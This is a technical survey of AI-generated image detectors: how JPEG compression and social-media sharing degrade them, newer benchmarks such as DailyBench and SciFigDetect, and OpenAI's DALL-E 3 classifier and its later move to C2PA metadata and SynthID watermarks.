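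A more thorough remedy is to make each fake from a real photograph. Researchers can pass a photograph through a generator's encoder and decoder to get a near-identical copy with the same dimensions, then save both versions in the same format. B-Free and DDA (Dual Data Alignment) are two detectors trained on such data. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which introduced B-Free, also uses copies with a replaced background so that the training data include local edits. For testing, its researchers recompressed GenImage fakes to roughly the quality of the photographs and added a dataset in which neither the real nor the fake images had undergone JPEG compression.

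*HEDGE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects results for three detectors that had nearly the same balanced accuracy on GenImage: 89.6% for B-Free, 88.9% for DDA and 88.6% for AIDE, which combines CLIP features with JPEG-style frequency coefficients. After compression at quality 90, B-Free and DDA scored 90.2% and 88.7%, but AIDE fell to 55.3%. In a separate test, *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compressed every GenImage fake at quality 96 to remove the compression bias, and AIDE scored 61.2%. Such a large drop after light compression suggests that AIDE had relied heavily on file history, although compression could also have destroyed fragile traces of synthesis, which would explain part of the drop.

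Matched data do not guarantee a good detector. Another detector trained on such data, which Wu and colleagues list as Aligned, averaged only 57.7% on five standard benchmarks before any extra compression. Other false clues can remain in matched data. Stable Diffusion learned from a different collection of photographs than ImageNet, so a detector trained on GenImage might learn to tell the styles of the two collections apart. If a generator embeds a watermark, the detector might learn to rely on it, which would not help it detect images from other generators.

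A detector trained on near-identical copies may also flag a genuine photograph someone has only sharpened with an AI tool, much as Corvi2023 flagged re-encoded photographs.

### How compression disrupts neighbouring pixels

Even a detector that has learned only genuine traces can lose them when somebody compresses the image. A good example is NPR, short for Neighbouring Pixel Relationships, which Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*. It divides an image into blocks of two by two pixels. For a block with pixels w₁ to w₄, it subtracts the first from each of them:

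(0, w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁, w₄ − w₁)

NPR uses a small CNN to classify an image from only the differences between pixels within blocks of four. Nearest-neighbour upsampling makes all four pixels equal, so every difference is 0. The generator's later filters change the pixel values, but the same filters apply at every position and can leave a regular relationship within the blocks. Tan and colleagues trained NPR on four categories of ProGAN images. Its mean accuracy across 28 generators, including many diffusion models, was 92.2%, compared with 79.8% for the CLIP method of Ojha and colleagues. The main experiments included no test with compressed images.

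The next table shows why that matters. It follows one row of a grey eight-by-eight block in which all rows are identical, straight after upsampling and without any later filter:

| Version | Pixel values | Right pixel minus left pixel in each pair |
|---|---|---|
| After upsampling | 100, 100, 104, 104, 102, 102, 106, 106 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JPEG at quality 95 | 100, 100, 104, 105, 101, 102, 106, 106 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
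| JPEG at quality 87 | 101, 100, 104, 105, 101, 102, 106, 105 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |

No pixel changes by more than one level out of 255, but half the pairs no longer match at quality 95, and none match at quality 87. The remaining differences look like the slight unevenness of an ordinary photograph.

In *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 17 generators and developed SDAIE, a detector that relies on traces of cameras instead of traces of generators. Its feature extractor learned from 930,000 photographs to predict 14 metadata entries, such as camera model, focal length and exposure time. To keep it from using the scene, the researchers passed the photographs through 30 filters that preserve only fine detail, and they discarded the positions of the image patches. SDAIE classifies images from their pixels alone, so removing the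 metadata doesn't affect it.

SDAIE's first version never trains on fakes. It describes the features v of photographs as a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions with weights π_k, means μ_k and covariances Σ_k:

p(v) = sum over k of π_k · N(v; μ_k, Σ_k)

An image counts as AI-generated if its p(v) is lower than that of about 98% of the photographs used to fit the mixture. This version had a mean accuracy of 89.3% on nine diffusion models and 71.7% on eight GANs. A positive result shows only that an image is unlike those photographs, which is weaker than evidence of synthesis. The second version also trains on ProGAN images, with a penalty that keeps its features close to the camera features.

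The table compares this second version with NPR, with and without random compression, blurring and shrinking during training. The test conditions were JPEG at quality 95, a blur with a standard deviation (sigma) of one pixel, and a reduction to half size:

| Detector | Unchanged | JPEG | Blurred | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, ordinary training | 92.1% | 50.1% | 53.0% | 76.9% |
| NPR, with augmentation | 87.5% | 72.9% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
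| SDAIE, ordinary training | 76.5% | 50.0% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SDAIE, with augmentation | 94.3% | 78.5% | 76.7% | 79.5% |

Without augmentation, both detectors dropped to chance accuracy after compression that a viewer would hardly notice. Camera traces are also faint, high-frequency patterns, so relying on them does not avoid the problem. Augmentation helped both detectors, but it made NPR less accurate on unchanged images. Even the better version of SDAIE lost almost 16 points at quality 95, although its training included qualities from 90 to 100.

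### Images before and after social networks

Laboratory compression only approximates what a website does. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. Telegram compressed them at quality 85 and reduced the height to 800 pixels. X used quality 87 and a maximum width of 1,200 pixels, but left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels untouched. Facebook reduced the width to 720 pixels and varied the quality between 61 and 92, depending on the image.

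Dell'Anna and colleagues trained several detectors on unshared photographs and on fakes from StyleGAN2 and SDXL. They then measured the share of images that each one labelled correctly before and after Facebook:

| Detector | StyleGAN2 fakes | SDXL fakes | Real portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR (CNN) | 100% → 0% | 100% → 21% | 100% → 100% |
| MISLNet (CNN) | 100% → 72% | 99% → 97% | 99% → 41% |
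| Modified ResNet-50 (CNN) | 100% → 85% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 96% |
| Prompt2Guard (CLIP transformer) | 93% → 2% | 100% → 97% | 99% → 100% |
| CLIP-D (CLIP transformer) | 94% → 80% | 100% → 98% | 95% → 79% |

X leaves small images unaltered, so they serve as a control. The NPR detector caught 43% of the fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which are 512 pixels square, both before and after upload to X. On the larger SDXL images, its detection rate dropped from 100% to 62% after upload, so the loss came from X's processing of the files.

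Architecture explains little of the difference between detectors. The modified ResNet-50, which uses Gragnaniello and colleagues' design with much stronger augmentation, held up well. Prompt2Guard, a transformer trained without JPEG augmentation, missed almost all StyleGAN2 fakes, while the performance of CLIP-D, which was trained with JPEG compression, dropped much less. MISLNet, built around Bayar and Stamm's constrained first layer, flagged 59% of real portraits as fake after Facebook had processed them. Sharing an image can therefore cause either missed fakes or false alarms, depending on what the detector has learned.

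These tests used only two of the eight TrueFake generators for training. They varied the website but not the number of times an image was shared, so they show how much a single upload worsens detection.

### Single operations and chains of reposting

The best detectors of 2026 handle individual operations far better. Cao and colleagues developed PROBE, a training method that adds realistic generated images that are hard for a detector to classify. They tested a version built on DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer, using GenImage with all fakes compressed at quality 96. Its balanced accuracy was 96.8% without further changes and stayed above 90% with JPEG quality 65, a blur with a sigma of 2 or a reduction to half size. The next best detector was 8.5 to 11.7 points behind in these conditions. Cao and colleagues did not report the same robustness tests for their ResNet-50 version, whose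 balanced accuracy was only 78.4% without further changes.

HEDGE, by Wu and colleagues, combines four DINOv3 networks with one based on another pretrained model. On 2,000 high-resolution images from outside its training data, its balanced accuracy never fell below 97.9%, even when the images were compressed to quality 40, reduced to half size or given the same strong blur. DDA's accuracy dropped from about 84% to 76% at quality 40.

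The picture changes with RealChain, a dataset of images that have gone through several steps, such as compression by different platforms and editing by users. Wu and colleagues compared HEDGE with published results for other detectors. Among them was REM, which uses DINOv3 features to model real images:

| Detector | Real images labelled real | Fakes caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
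| AIDE | 98.8% | 1.3% | 50.0% |
| Frozen CLIP (Ojha and colleagues) | 95.8% | 6.9% | 51.3% |
| NPR | 73.5% | 37.9% | 55.7% |
| DDA | 79.3% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| REM | 85.3% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| HEDGE | 98.7% | 87.8% | 93.2% |

AIDE labelled 98.8% of the real images and 98.7% of the fakes as real, so its "real" label carried almost no information. HEDGE did much better, but its training data included images that had already circulated on social media. In a collection of 10,000 such images, 100 of them fake, HEDGE would catch about 88 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 129 real images.

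The size of the drop is uncertain because the undegraded RealChain images are not public. DDA averaged 92.1% on five standard benchmarks and 65.8% on RealChain, but some of that gap could come from harder images. Another indication comes from the public test set of the NTIRE 2026 challenge, where HEDGE's self-reported AUC fell from 99.0 on clean images to 90.9 on distorted ones. It fell even though HEDGE had been trained on official challenge data with the organisers' software for combining random distortions. Single operations had barely affected the same ensemble.

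The website rules that Dell'Anna and colleagues recorded show how mild steps can add up. Telegram would shrink a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image to 800 by 800 and compress it at quality 85. Posting it on Facebook would then shrink it to 720 by 720 and compress it again. The final image would have 70% of its original width, and neither compression would use a quality setting below 61. Both values are well within the range where HEDGE scored at least 97.9% when tested on one operation at a time.

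Resizing a JPEG and compressing it again adds new errors to those from the first compression. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels and shifts the picture's details relative to the grid of eight-by-eight blocks, so coefficients that were whole multiples of the quantisation step no longer are, and the software rounds them again. A detector's training data may also have included blurred images and compressed images, but none that were both.

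Testing a detector on images altered by a single operation, such as compression or resizing, measures its sensitivity to that change. Applying several operations in sequence is closer to what happens to a widely shared picture. Detectors are likely to be less reliable against someone who deliberately tries to evade them, which neither test measures.

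## Benchmarks built from current generators and from images found online

The standard test sets consist mostly of images that researchers generated themselves with models that are now old. GenImage, for example, has none from a generator released after 2022. Newer benchmarks try to be more realistic. Some collect images posted online, which cover many subjects and have gone through real editing and sharing, but researchers have to trust the poster or the platform about which images are AI-generated. Others use the latest commercial generators, so the origin of each fake is certain, but the files have never been shared online.

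### Three collections of images found online

*Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve detectors on three collections of images found online. The largest, Chameleon, has about 26,000 real and generated images. Its fakes come from AI art communities, were made by unknown generators, and had to pass a test with human viewers. SynthWildX has 500 real and 1,500 generated images from X, where tags and annotations attribute the fakes to DALL-E 3, Midjourney or Adobe Firefly. WildRF has images from Reddit, Facebook and X that vary widely in size, format and editing, and the generators of its fakes are unknown.

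Chameleon contains only fakes that convinced people, so a score on it does not estimate accuracy across all AI-generated images online. Its images are closer to the ones people would want a detector's help with.

The same paper introduces PRL, a detector that builds on DINOv3 and learns from the same pairs of photographs and reconstructed copies as DDA. The training software divides both images in a pair into 21 by 21 patches and creates two mixed images, swapping a different rectangle of patches in each. Because a transformer combines information from all the patches, swapping some also changes the scores of patches that stayed the same. Labeling every patch real or synthetic by its origin wouldn't account for this effect.

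PRL therefore learns from changes in score. Let Δ be a patch's score in the mixed image with more synthetic patches minus its score in the other one. For patches that are real in the less synthetic image, the relative response is:

τ = (mean Δ of patches that became synthetic) − (mean Δ of patches that stayed real)

The loss is log(1 + e^−τ), which falls as τ grows. If the scores of patches that stayed real rise by 0.3 because of their new neighbours, while the scores of those that became synthetic rise by 1.5, then τ is the difference, 1.2, and the loss is 0.26. If both groups' scores rose equally, τ would be 0 and the loss 0.69. A corresponding term covers patches that change from synthetic to real. In use, the detector gives one score for a whole image.

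The table shows balanced accuracy. UnivFD is the linear classifier on frozen CLIP features by Ojha and colleagues, and NPR is the small CNN that examines differences between neighbouring pixels:

| Detector | Fakes used for training | Chameleon | SynthWildX | WildRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | ProGAN | 50.7% | 52.3% | 55.1% |
| NPR | ProGAN | 52.3% | 49.8% | 59.3% |
| DRCT | Diffusion images and reconstructed pictures | 68.9% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
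| GAPL | Images from several thousand generators | 69.3% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| DDA | Photographs reconstructed by Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| PRL | Same as DDA | 90.0% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

PRL's results varied little by source within SynthWildX and WildRF. On SynthWildX, it scored 94.9% for DALL-E 3, 94.6% for Midjourney and 91.3% for Firefly. On WildRF, it scored 97.2% for both Facebook and Reddit and 98.4% for X. It averaged 96.4% on eight standard benchmarks, but only 55.3% on the face swaps in the 2020 test set.

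Wang and colleagues also tested compressed images from AutoSplice, a set of real photographs in which DALL-E 2 has replaced one object. These are the balanced accuracies at three JPEG quality settings:

| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 90 | Quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 51.4% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| UnivFD | 64.3% | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| DRCT | 70.0% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| DDA | 73.1% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
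| GAPL | 82.6% | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| PRL | 86.5% | 84.7% | 80.4% |

PRL's lead was smaller on fully generated images. Wang and colleagues compressed, resized or blurred GenImage images, one change at a time and at different strengths. Across the 14 test conditions, PRL averaged 92.1%, compared with 91.7% for GAPL and 90.6% for DDA. GAPL and DDA both did better than PRL on images reduced to half size or compressed below quality 80.

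### Comparisons with untuned rivals

Wang and colleagues ran the other detectors as released, some of which use older pretrained models. To measure the effect of the pretrained model, they rebuilt DDA on DINOv3. Its average over all 11 benchmarks rose from 89.2% to 93.2%, compared with 95.7% for PRL. The newer pretrained model therefore accounted for about 4 points of PRL's original 6.5-point lead. On Chameleon, the rebuilt DDA beat PRL with 91.8%.

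PRL may also have benefited slightly from the choice of the three adjustable weights in its loss. The chosen values gave the best average on four of the test benchmarks, including Chameleon and WildRF. Other values between 0.1 and 0.5 lowered that average by at most 1.5 points, so the choice can explain only a small part of PRL's lead.

Wang and colleagues compressed the fakes in four of the standard benchmarks at quality 96 to remove file format as a clue. NPR then labelled every real image fake and every fake real on CRN and IMLE, the two models that generate street scenes, for a balanced accuracy of 0%. The 2020 test set stores its real images as PNGs, so compressing only the fakes may have reversed the false clue there instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues did not compress the fakes in the online collections this way.

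Differences in image preparation can also make published scores hard to compare. The PRL paper reports a balanced accuracy of 51.1% on GenImage for SAFE, a small CNN-based detector from 2025, while *DailyBench*, another 2026 benchmark study, reports 95.6% on the same benchmark. Compression of the fakes probably explains much of the gap, although the two teams may also have used different released versions.

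### Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2

The online collections contain real-world images, but not necessarily recent ones. SynthWildX has no images from a generator released after 2023. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images from newer generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. They selected real images with a shortest side of at least 512 pixels and a high score from a program that rates visual appeal. They used a language model that accepts images to describe each picture, then gave the descriptions to seven generators as prompts. They then discarded unattractive fakes.

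They ran 16 detectors as released, along with their own, FPD. According to the paper, these versions had learned from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but B-Free and DDA had in fact trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table gives results for ten of the detectors at a threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Nano Banana 2: real images labelled real | Nano Banana 2: fakes caught | GPT-Image 2: real images labelled real | GPT-Image 2: fakes caught |
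|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 99.6% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| B-Free | 91.0% | 0.8% | 89.1% | 0.7% |
| ForgeLens | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 98.9% |
| SAFE | 97.1% | 5.3% | 94.2% | 77.7% |
| DINO-Det | 94.7% | 29.4% | 93.8% | 54.4% |
| FPD | 88.5% | 33.0% | 88.9% | 59.0% |
| PROBE | 89.8% | 42.5% | 86.9% | 36.1% |
| DDA | 86.1% | 45.3% | 84.3% | 51.1% |
| OmniAID | 89.8% | 54.9% | 89.1% | 29.2% |
| NPR | 63.7% | 59.2% | 62.0% | 91.2% |

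Among detectors that labelled at least 80% of real images correctly, OmniAID did best on Nano Banana 2, detecting 54.9% of its fakes. The test had only 245 fakes from Nano Banana 2 and 274 from GPT-Image 2, so OmniAID's result has a margin of error of about six points. Sampling error cannot explain the near-total failures, however, because a detector that misses all 245 fakes very likely has a true detection rate below about 1.2%.

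ForgeLens detected almost every GPT-Image 2 fake without a false alarm, but none from Nano Banana 2 and only 0.2% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The GPT-Image 2 files evidently contain something similar to what ForgeLens learned to recognise. This could be a trace of synthesis or a side effect of how OpenAI's service prepares its files, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

*Fleet* (2026) found a similar failure with Nano Banana Pro, another Google generator. SAFE detected 0.1% of Nano Banana Pro images, but 94.8% of OmniGen2 images and 100% of ProGAN images. AIDE detected 4.5% of the Nano Banana Pro images, though it labelled 98.6% of the real images correctly.

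Average accuracy across all seven generators in *DailyBench* was 67.7% for DDA, 70.6% for PROBE, 76.5% for DINO-Det and 79.8% for FPD. FPD's lead should be treated with caution because its developers also built the benchmark.

These averages rose when Jiang and colleagues retrained most of the detectors on real images and fakes from Qwen-Image, a newer open model from 2025. UnivFD improved from 49.8% to 79.0%, NPR from 67.5% to 89.0%, B-Free from 52.7% to 91.8% and FPD from 79.8% to 96.0%. Part of the gain came from the test including a newer version of Qwen-Image. Still, NPR's result shows that a small CNN can recognise many modern fakes after suitable training.

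However, the retrained detectors often did badly on the online collections. The retrained DDA scored 64.7% on Chameleon and 38.4% on the DALL-E 3 images in SynthWildX. In the PRL paper, the original DDA scored 82.4% and 92.2% on the same sets. Replacing the old training data with data from a single new generator can fix some of a detector's failures while introducing others.

Local edits were even harder to detect. *DailyBench* includes photographs in which an AI model has removed or replaced an object or filled a random rectangle. On those edited with FLUX-Fill, an inpainting model, 15 of the 17 detectors had a balanced accuracy between 45% and 55%. Training on fully generated Qwen-Image pictures did not solve this, as the best average across all the editing tools was then 63.2%. PRL has the highest average on these edits in its own paper, at 68.3%, but the table there omits PROBE, which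 averaged 70.8% in *DailyBench*.

### Scientific figures and documents

Current generators can produce scientific figures as well as photographs. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of illustrations, overview diagrams and experimental figures, built from openly licensed papers. For each figure, one program extracted the relevant content from the paper and another analysed the layout. A third combined their results into a prompt for Nano Banana Pro or GPT-image-1.5. A reviewing program then scored the generated figure for faithfulness to academic style, appearance and logic, and rejected it if the average was below 0.6. The benchmark has 72,965 real figures, 50,379 from Nano Banana Pro and 100,428 from GPT-image-1.5.

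Hu and colleagues first tested nine detectors without training them on scientific figures. CNNSpot caught 2.7% of the fakes and NPR 13.2%. AIDE caught the most, 15.3%, but also wrongly flagged 11.3% of real figures. Hu and colleagues call LGrad the strongest detector, with an average of 53.7%, but this average weights real and fake figures equally, whereas most of the other detectors' averages count the two generators separately. NPR is slightly ahead, at 54.1%, if balanced accuracy is calculated for every detector.

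They then trained the detectors on one or both generators, keeping all figures from the same paper together so that none appeared in both training and test data. The table shows four of them. PatchFor is a detector from 2020 that classifies small patches, and Effort adapts only part of CLIP's weights:

| Detector | Generators used for training | Real figures labelled real | GPT-image-1.5 figures caught | Nano Banana Pro figures caught |
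|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchFor | Nano Banana Pro | 90.3% | 6.0% | 53.3% |
| PatchFor | GPT-image-1.5 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 8.4% |
| PatchFor | Both | 98.2% | 95.1% | 11.6% |
| CNNSpot | Nano Banana Pro | 98.7% | 40.0% | 78.5% |
| CNNSpot | GPT-image-1.5 | 97.9% | 78.0% | 11.1% |
| CNNSpot | Both | 94.8% | 78.8% | 73.9% |
| NPR | Nano Banana Pro | 65.8% | 87.7% | 98.9% |
| NPR | GPT-image-1.5 | 81.4% | 97.0% | 51.2% |
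| NPR | Both | 93.8% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| Effort | Nano Banana Pro | 99.7% | 28.4% | 97.6% |
| Effort | GPT-image-1.5 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Effort | Both | 98.3% | 95.8% | 92.6% |

PatchFor's 11.6% is the most surprising result because its training data included Nano Banana Pro figures. It detected 53.3% of that generator's figures when trained on them alone, so adding the GPT figures made it worse at detecting them. The GPT fakes were twice as numerous and may have had traces that were easier to learn, which could have kept the network from learning the others. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The other eight detectors all detected at least two thirds of the Nano Banana Pro figures after training on both generators.

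Detectors trained on figures from only one generator generalised poorly to the other. Across all nine detectors, those trained on Nano Banana Pro caught 83.3% of its figures but 48.7% of those from GPT-image-1.5. Those trained on GPT-image-1.5 caught 87.5% of its figures but only 26.1% of those from Nano Banana Pro.

Hu and colleagues resized the generated figures to match the real ones and simplified the colours of diagrams, which may have influenced these results. Resizing could give detectors a false clue, and both steps could erase traces of synthesis. Compressing the test figures afterwards as JPEGs at quality 95 lowered the average accuracy of Effort, trained on both generators, from 95.6% to 71.6%.

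Other benchmarks cover everyday documents. *TextRich* (2026) has 12,095 real and GPT-Image-2 text-heavy images in six categories. It found that a detector based on neighbouring pixels could do well overall but had trouble with structured layouts and common post-processing. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also includes local edits to receipts, documents and web screenshots. The only synthetic content in such an image may be a new amount on a receipt, and the image has few of the natural textures that most detectors learned from.

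### Training on thousands of generators

In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) give the best evidence that broader training data can help detectors keep up with new generators. They downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and produced about 400 images with each. Most of these generators are versions of Stable Diffusion adapted by hobbyists. The full dataset also includes images from other open models and commercial products, for a total of 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators.

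To measure the effect of variety, Park and Owens trained detectors on between 3 and 3,333 of the downloaded generators, using 100,000 images each time. Performance rose steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then began to level off. It also improved on GANs and on diffusion models that generate pixels directly, although all the training generators were latent diffusion models. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen generators gave better results than training on ten popular ones at every dataset size. The difference was larger in accuracy than in AP, which suggests that variety also helps set the decision threshold.

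Using different types of generator also helped. A set of 774,000 images from 19 hand-picked generators, including GANs, worked about as well as 1.9 million images from the thousands of latent diffusion models. Combining the two sets worked better than either alone.

The final test used 26,000 images from 21 generators outside the training data, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1. The best detector had an AP of 98.7 and an accuracy of 89.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on GenImage was 81.8% accurate, UnivFD 54.0% and CNNSpot 51.3%.

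Park and Owens also found that a modern CNN and a transformer performed similarly. Training the whole network worked better than freezing it, the opposite of what Ojha and colleagues had found when training on ProGAN images alone. The two findings are compatible, because a network is less likely to learn one generator's peculiarities when it trains on images from thousands of generators.

Park and Owens saved nearly all the fakes as PNGs but kept the real images in their original formats, many of them JPEGs, so a detector can learn to use compression traces as a false clue. They applied random compression during training, but this does not fully remove the clue. The problem may help explain why GAPL, another detector trained on the same dataset, scored only 69.3% on Chameleon. Park and Owens warn that error rates are "still too high for many critical applications".

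PROBE uses fewer resources, searching a single generator for images that the detector gets wrong. In tests by Cao and colleagues on seven benchmarks, this raised the average balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 14.6 points and of a DINOv2 detector by 6.5. Second and third rounds of the search added only 1.3 and 0.7 points for the ResNet-50. Cao and colleagues retrained CNNSpot and UnivFD for the comparison but used the other competing detectors as released. PROBE's 70.6% in *DailyBench* shows that hard examples from an old generator only partly substitute for images from new ones.

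### Updating a detector from a few images

Continual learning updates an existing detector instead of training it again on everything. The main difficulty is forgetting: changing the weights to recognise a new generator can damage the detector's ability to recognise old ones. In the release-order study with 27 generators, which a different team from the developers of PRL carried out, Wang and colleagues estimate the increase in error on the old data as:

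forgetting ≈ ½ · (θ_new − θ_old)ᵀ H (θ_new − θ_old)

θ_old and θ_new are the weights before and after the update, and H describes how sharply the old error rises in each direction. The formula assumes that the old weights were close to the best ones for the old data. Forgetting then grows with the square of the distance, so moving only a fifth of the way to θ_new would cut the estimate to a twenty-fifth.

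The method therefore moves only part of the way. It first trains on the new images, with a penalty for changes that H marks as harmful, and then averages the two sets of weights:

θ = ((T − 1)/T) · θ_old + (1/T) · θ_new

T is the number of generators learned so far, so each new one has a smaller effect. The detector also keeps 500 old images and trains on them again.

Wang and colleagues began with a CLIP transformer trained on about 360,000 real and ProGAN images. They updated it whenever accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%, which happened 13 times. Each update used between 100 and 1,000 training images, about 7,300 in all. The table compares the results after the last update, with forgetting measured as the average loss of accuracy on a generator since the detector first learned it:

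| Method | Average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on each new generator | 73.9% | 23.0 points |
| Continual learning by Wang and colleagues | 92.3% | 8.9 points |
| Retraining on all accumulated data | 96.0% | 1.8 points |

The small updates came within 3.7 points of the accuracy of full retraining. Average accuracy fell most with the update for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 96.2% to 87.4%. This was the first update with a dataset stored as JPEGs instead of PNGs, so the change of format may have caused much of the forgetting.

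Even less data may be enough for a rough detector. MAFL, Zhang and colleagues' method for discouraging a CLIP-based network from learning generator-specific features, was more than 80% accurate on public datasets after training on only 320 images. That is impressive for so few examples, but it still mislabeled up to one image in five.

Neither study measures how long an update takes in practice. Wang and colleagues used existing datasets. A company that runs a detector must first notice a new generator, then collect images known to come from it, retrain the detector, and check that it still works on older generators. Until then, users have only the old version, which may catch almost none of the new images. A generator's maker can train a detector before release, but outside developers can usually start collecting images only afterward.

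## OpenAI's detector for DALL-E 3 images and its later turn to watermarks

A company that makes an image generator is well placed to detect its output. It can create as many training images as it needs, knows for certain where they came from, and can start work on a detector before the public has access to the model. OpenAI built such a detector for DALL-E 3, the generator it added to ChatGPT in September 2023. The detector estimated how likely DALL-E 3 was to have made a given image, so it was a tool for attribution. OpenAI did not publish the detector's architecture, so it is unclear whether it was a CNN.

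### Why OpenAI first chose a classifier

OpenAI gave its reasons for building a detector in a case study for the Partnership on AI, an organisation that issues guidelines on synthetic media. Metadata was easy to add and anyone could read it, but a screenshot removed it, and few browsers and platforms displayed it. Watermarks also seemed relatively easy to evade, especially for somebody determined. A classifier was more likely to keep working after a crop or a screenshot.

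OpenAI announced the classifier in October 2023. In early internal tests, it was more than 99% accurate at identifying whether DALL-E had made an unmodified image. Accuracy stayed above 95% after common changes such as cropping, resizing and JPEG compression, and when text or cutouts from real images covered small parts of the picture.

The detector's main disadvantage was that the public could not use it, because OpenAI decided who had access. In January 2023, OpenAI had released a classifier for AI-written text, but it took the tool down in July because its accuracy was low and people might base important decisions on it despite the stated limitations. OpenAI therefore planned to offer the image classifier only to trusted testers at first.

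### The error rates from May 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access. The announcement, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), gives the results of internal tests on an early version. The last two columns of the table show how often the classifier's answer would be right for two different questions:

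| Source of the image | Flagged as DALL-E 3 | Right, if the question is "Did DALL-E 3 make it?" | Right, if the question is "Did AI make it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | about 98% | about 98% | about 98% |
| Other generators | about 5–10% | about 90–95% | about 5–10% |
| No AI | under 0.5% | over 99.5% | over 99.5% |

The classifier flags 5–10% of images from other generators. These flags are errors if the goal is to attribute images to DALL-E 3, but they are correct if the goal is to detect synthetic images in general, in which case the classifier misses the other 90–95%. Cross-generator tests of earlier detectors had the second goal, so researchers hoped for as many flags on unfamiliar generators as possible.

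Similar generators can leave similar traces, which may explain the confusion. In the GenImage tests, for example, a network trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 detected images from the closely related Wukong very well but images from Midjourney badly. OpenAI published only an overall range for other generators, which could hide equally large differences. Suppose a test contained equal numbers of images from ten other generators. If the classifier flagged 70% of the images from one generator and none from the other nine, the overall rate would be 7%. A flag would then be good evidence that an image did not come from any of those nine, but it would barely help distinguish DALL-E 3 from the tenth.

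Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation had little effect on the classifier's performance. OpenAI added that other modifications could reduce it, but did not name them or give figures in the text of the announcement.

### What a flag would prove

The value of a flag also depends on how common DALL-E 3 images are among those that somebody checks. Take an invented collection of 100,000 images in which 1% come from DALL-E 3, 20% come from other generators and the rest are photographs:

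| Source | Images | Flagged, if the rate for other generators is 5% | Flagged, if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 1,000 | 980 | 980 |
| Other generators | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Photographs | 79,000 | up to 395 | up to 395 |
| Total | 100,000 | up to 2,375 | up to 3,375 |

With 395 flagged photographs, DALL-E 3 made only 41% of the flagged images in the better case and 29% in the worse one. Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting images:

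P(DALL-E 3 | flag) = P(flag | DALL-E 3) · P(DALL-E 3) / P(flag)

P(flag) is the overall probability of a flag, which is the sum over all sources of P(flag | source) · P(source). With a rate of 5% for other generators, this gives:

(0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.005 × 0.79) = 0.0098 / 0.02375 ≈ 0.41

The main problem is images from other generators, not photographs. Even if the classifier never flagged a photograph, the share of flagged images from DALL-E 3 would rise only to between 33% and 49%. A flag is at least 196 times (0.98/0.005) as likely for a DALL-E 3 image as for a photograph, but only about 10 to 20 times as likely as for an image from another generator. Other generators' images are 20 times as common as DALL-E 3's in this collection, which cancels all or most of that advantage.

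The same classifier could be very reliable if an image had to be either a photograph or a DALL-E 3 picture. If both were equally likely, a flag would raise the probability that the image came from DALL-E 3 to 99.5%. But a journalist can rarely rule out other generators.

The classifier would do poorly on the collection as a test for AI images in general. It would flag only 1,980 to 2,980 of the 21,000 synthetic images, and its balanced accuracy would be 54% to 57%. If it didn't flag an image, the probability that the image was synthetic would fall only from 21% to about 19%.

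However, the absence of a flag would be strong evidence that DALL-E 3 in particular did not make an image. Only 20 of the roughly 97,000 unflagged images would come from DALL-E 3, so the probability that an image came from it would fall from 1% to about 0.02%. This assumes that nobody had edited the images in ways that make the classifier less accurate, which a person trying to hide an image's origin would have reason to do.

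### Signed metadata and a watermark from Google

In early 2024, OpenAI started attaching Content Credentials, which are signed metadata in the C2PA format, to DALL-E 3 images. If a user edited an image in ChatGPT, the metadata also recorded the edit. In May 2026, OpenAI added a watermark to the images from its tools, as it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The watermark is SynthID, which Google had introduced in 2023 for content from its own generators.

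OpenAI uses both because the signed record carries more information, while the watermark can survive some of the changes that destroy the record.

At the same time, OpenAI opened a preview of a public web page that checks an uploaded image for these two marks. If it finds neither, the result leaves open whether OpenAI's tools made the image. On 31 July, OpenAI extended SynthID and the checking tool to audio and gave developers automated access. On 5 October, it announced a watermark for text in the EU to comply with the EU AI Act.

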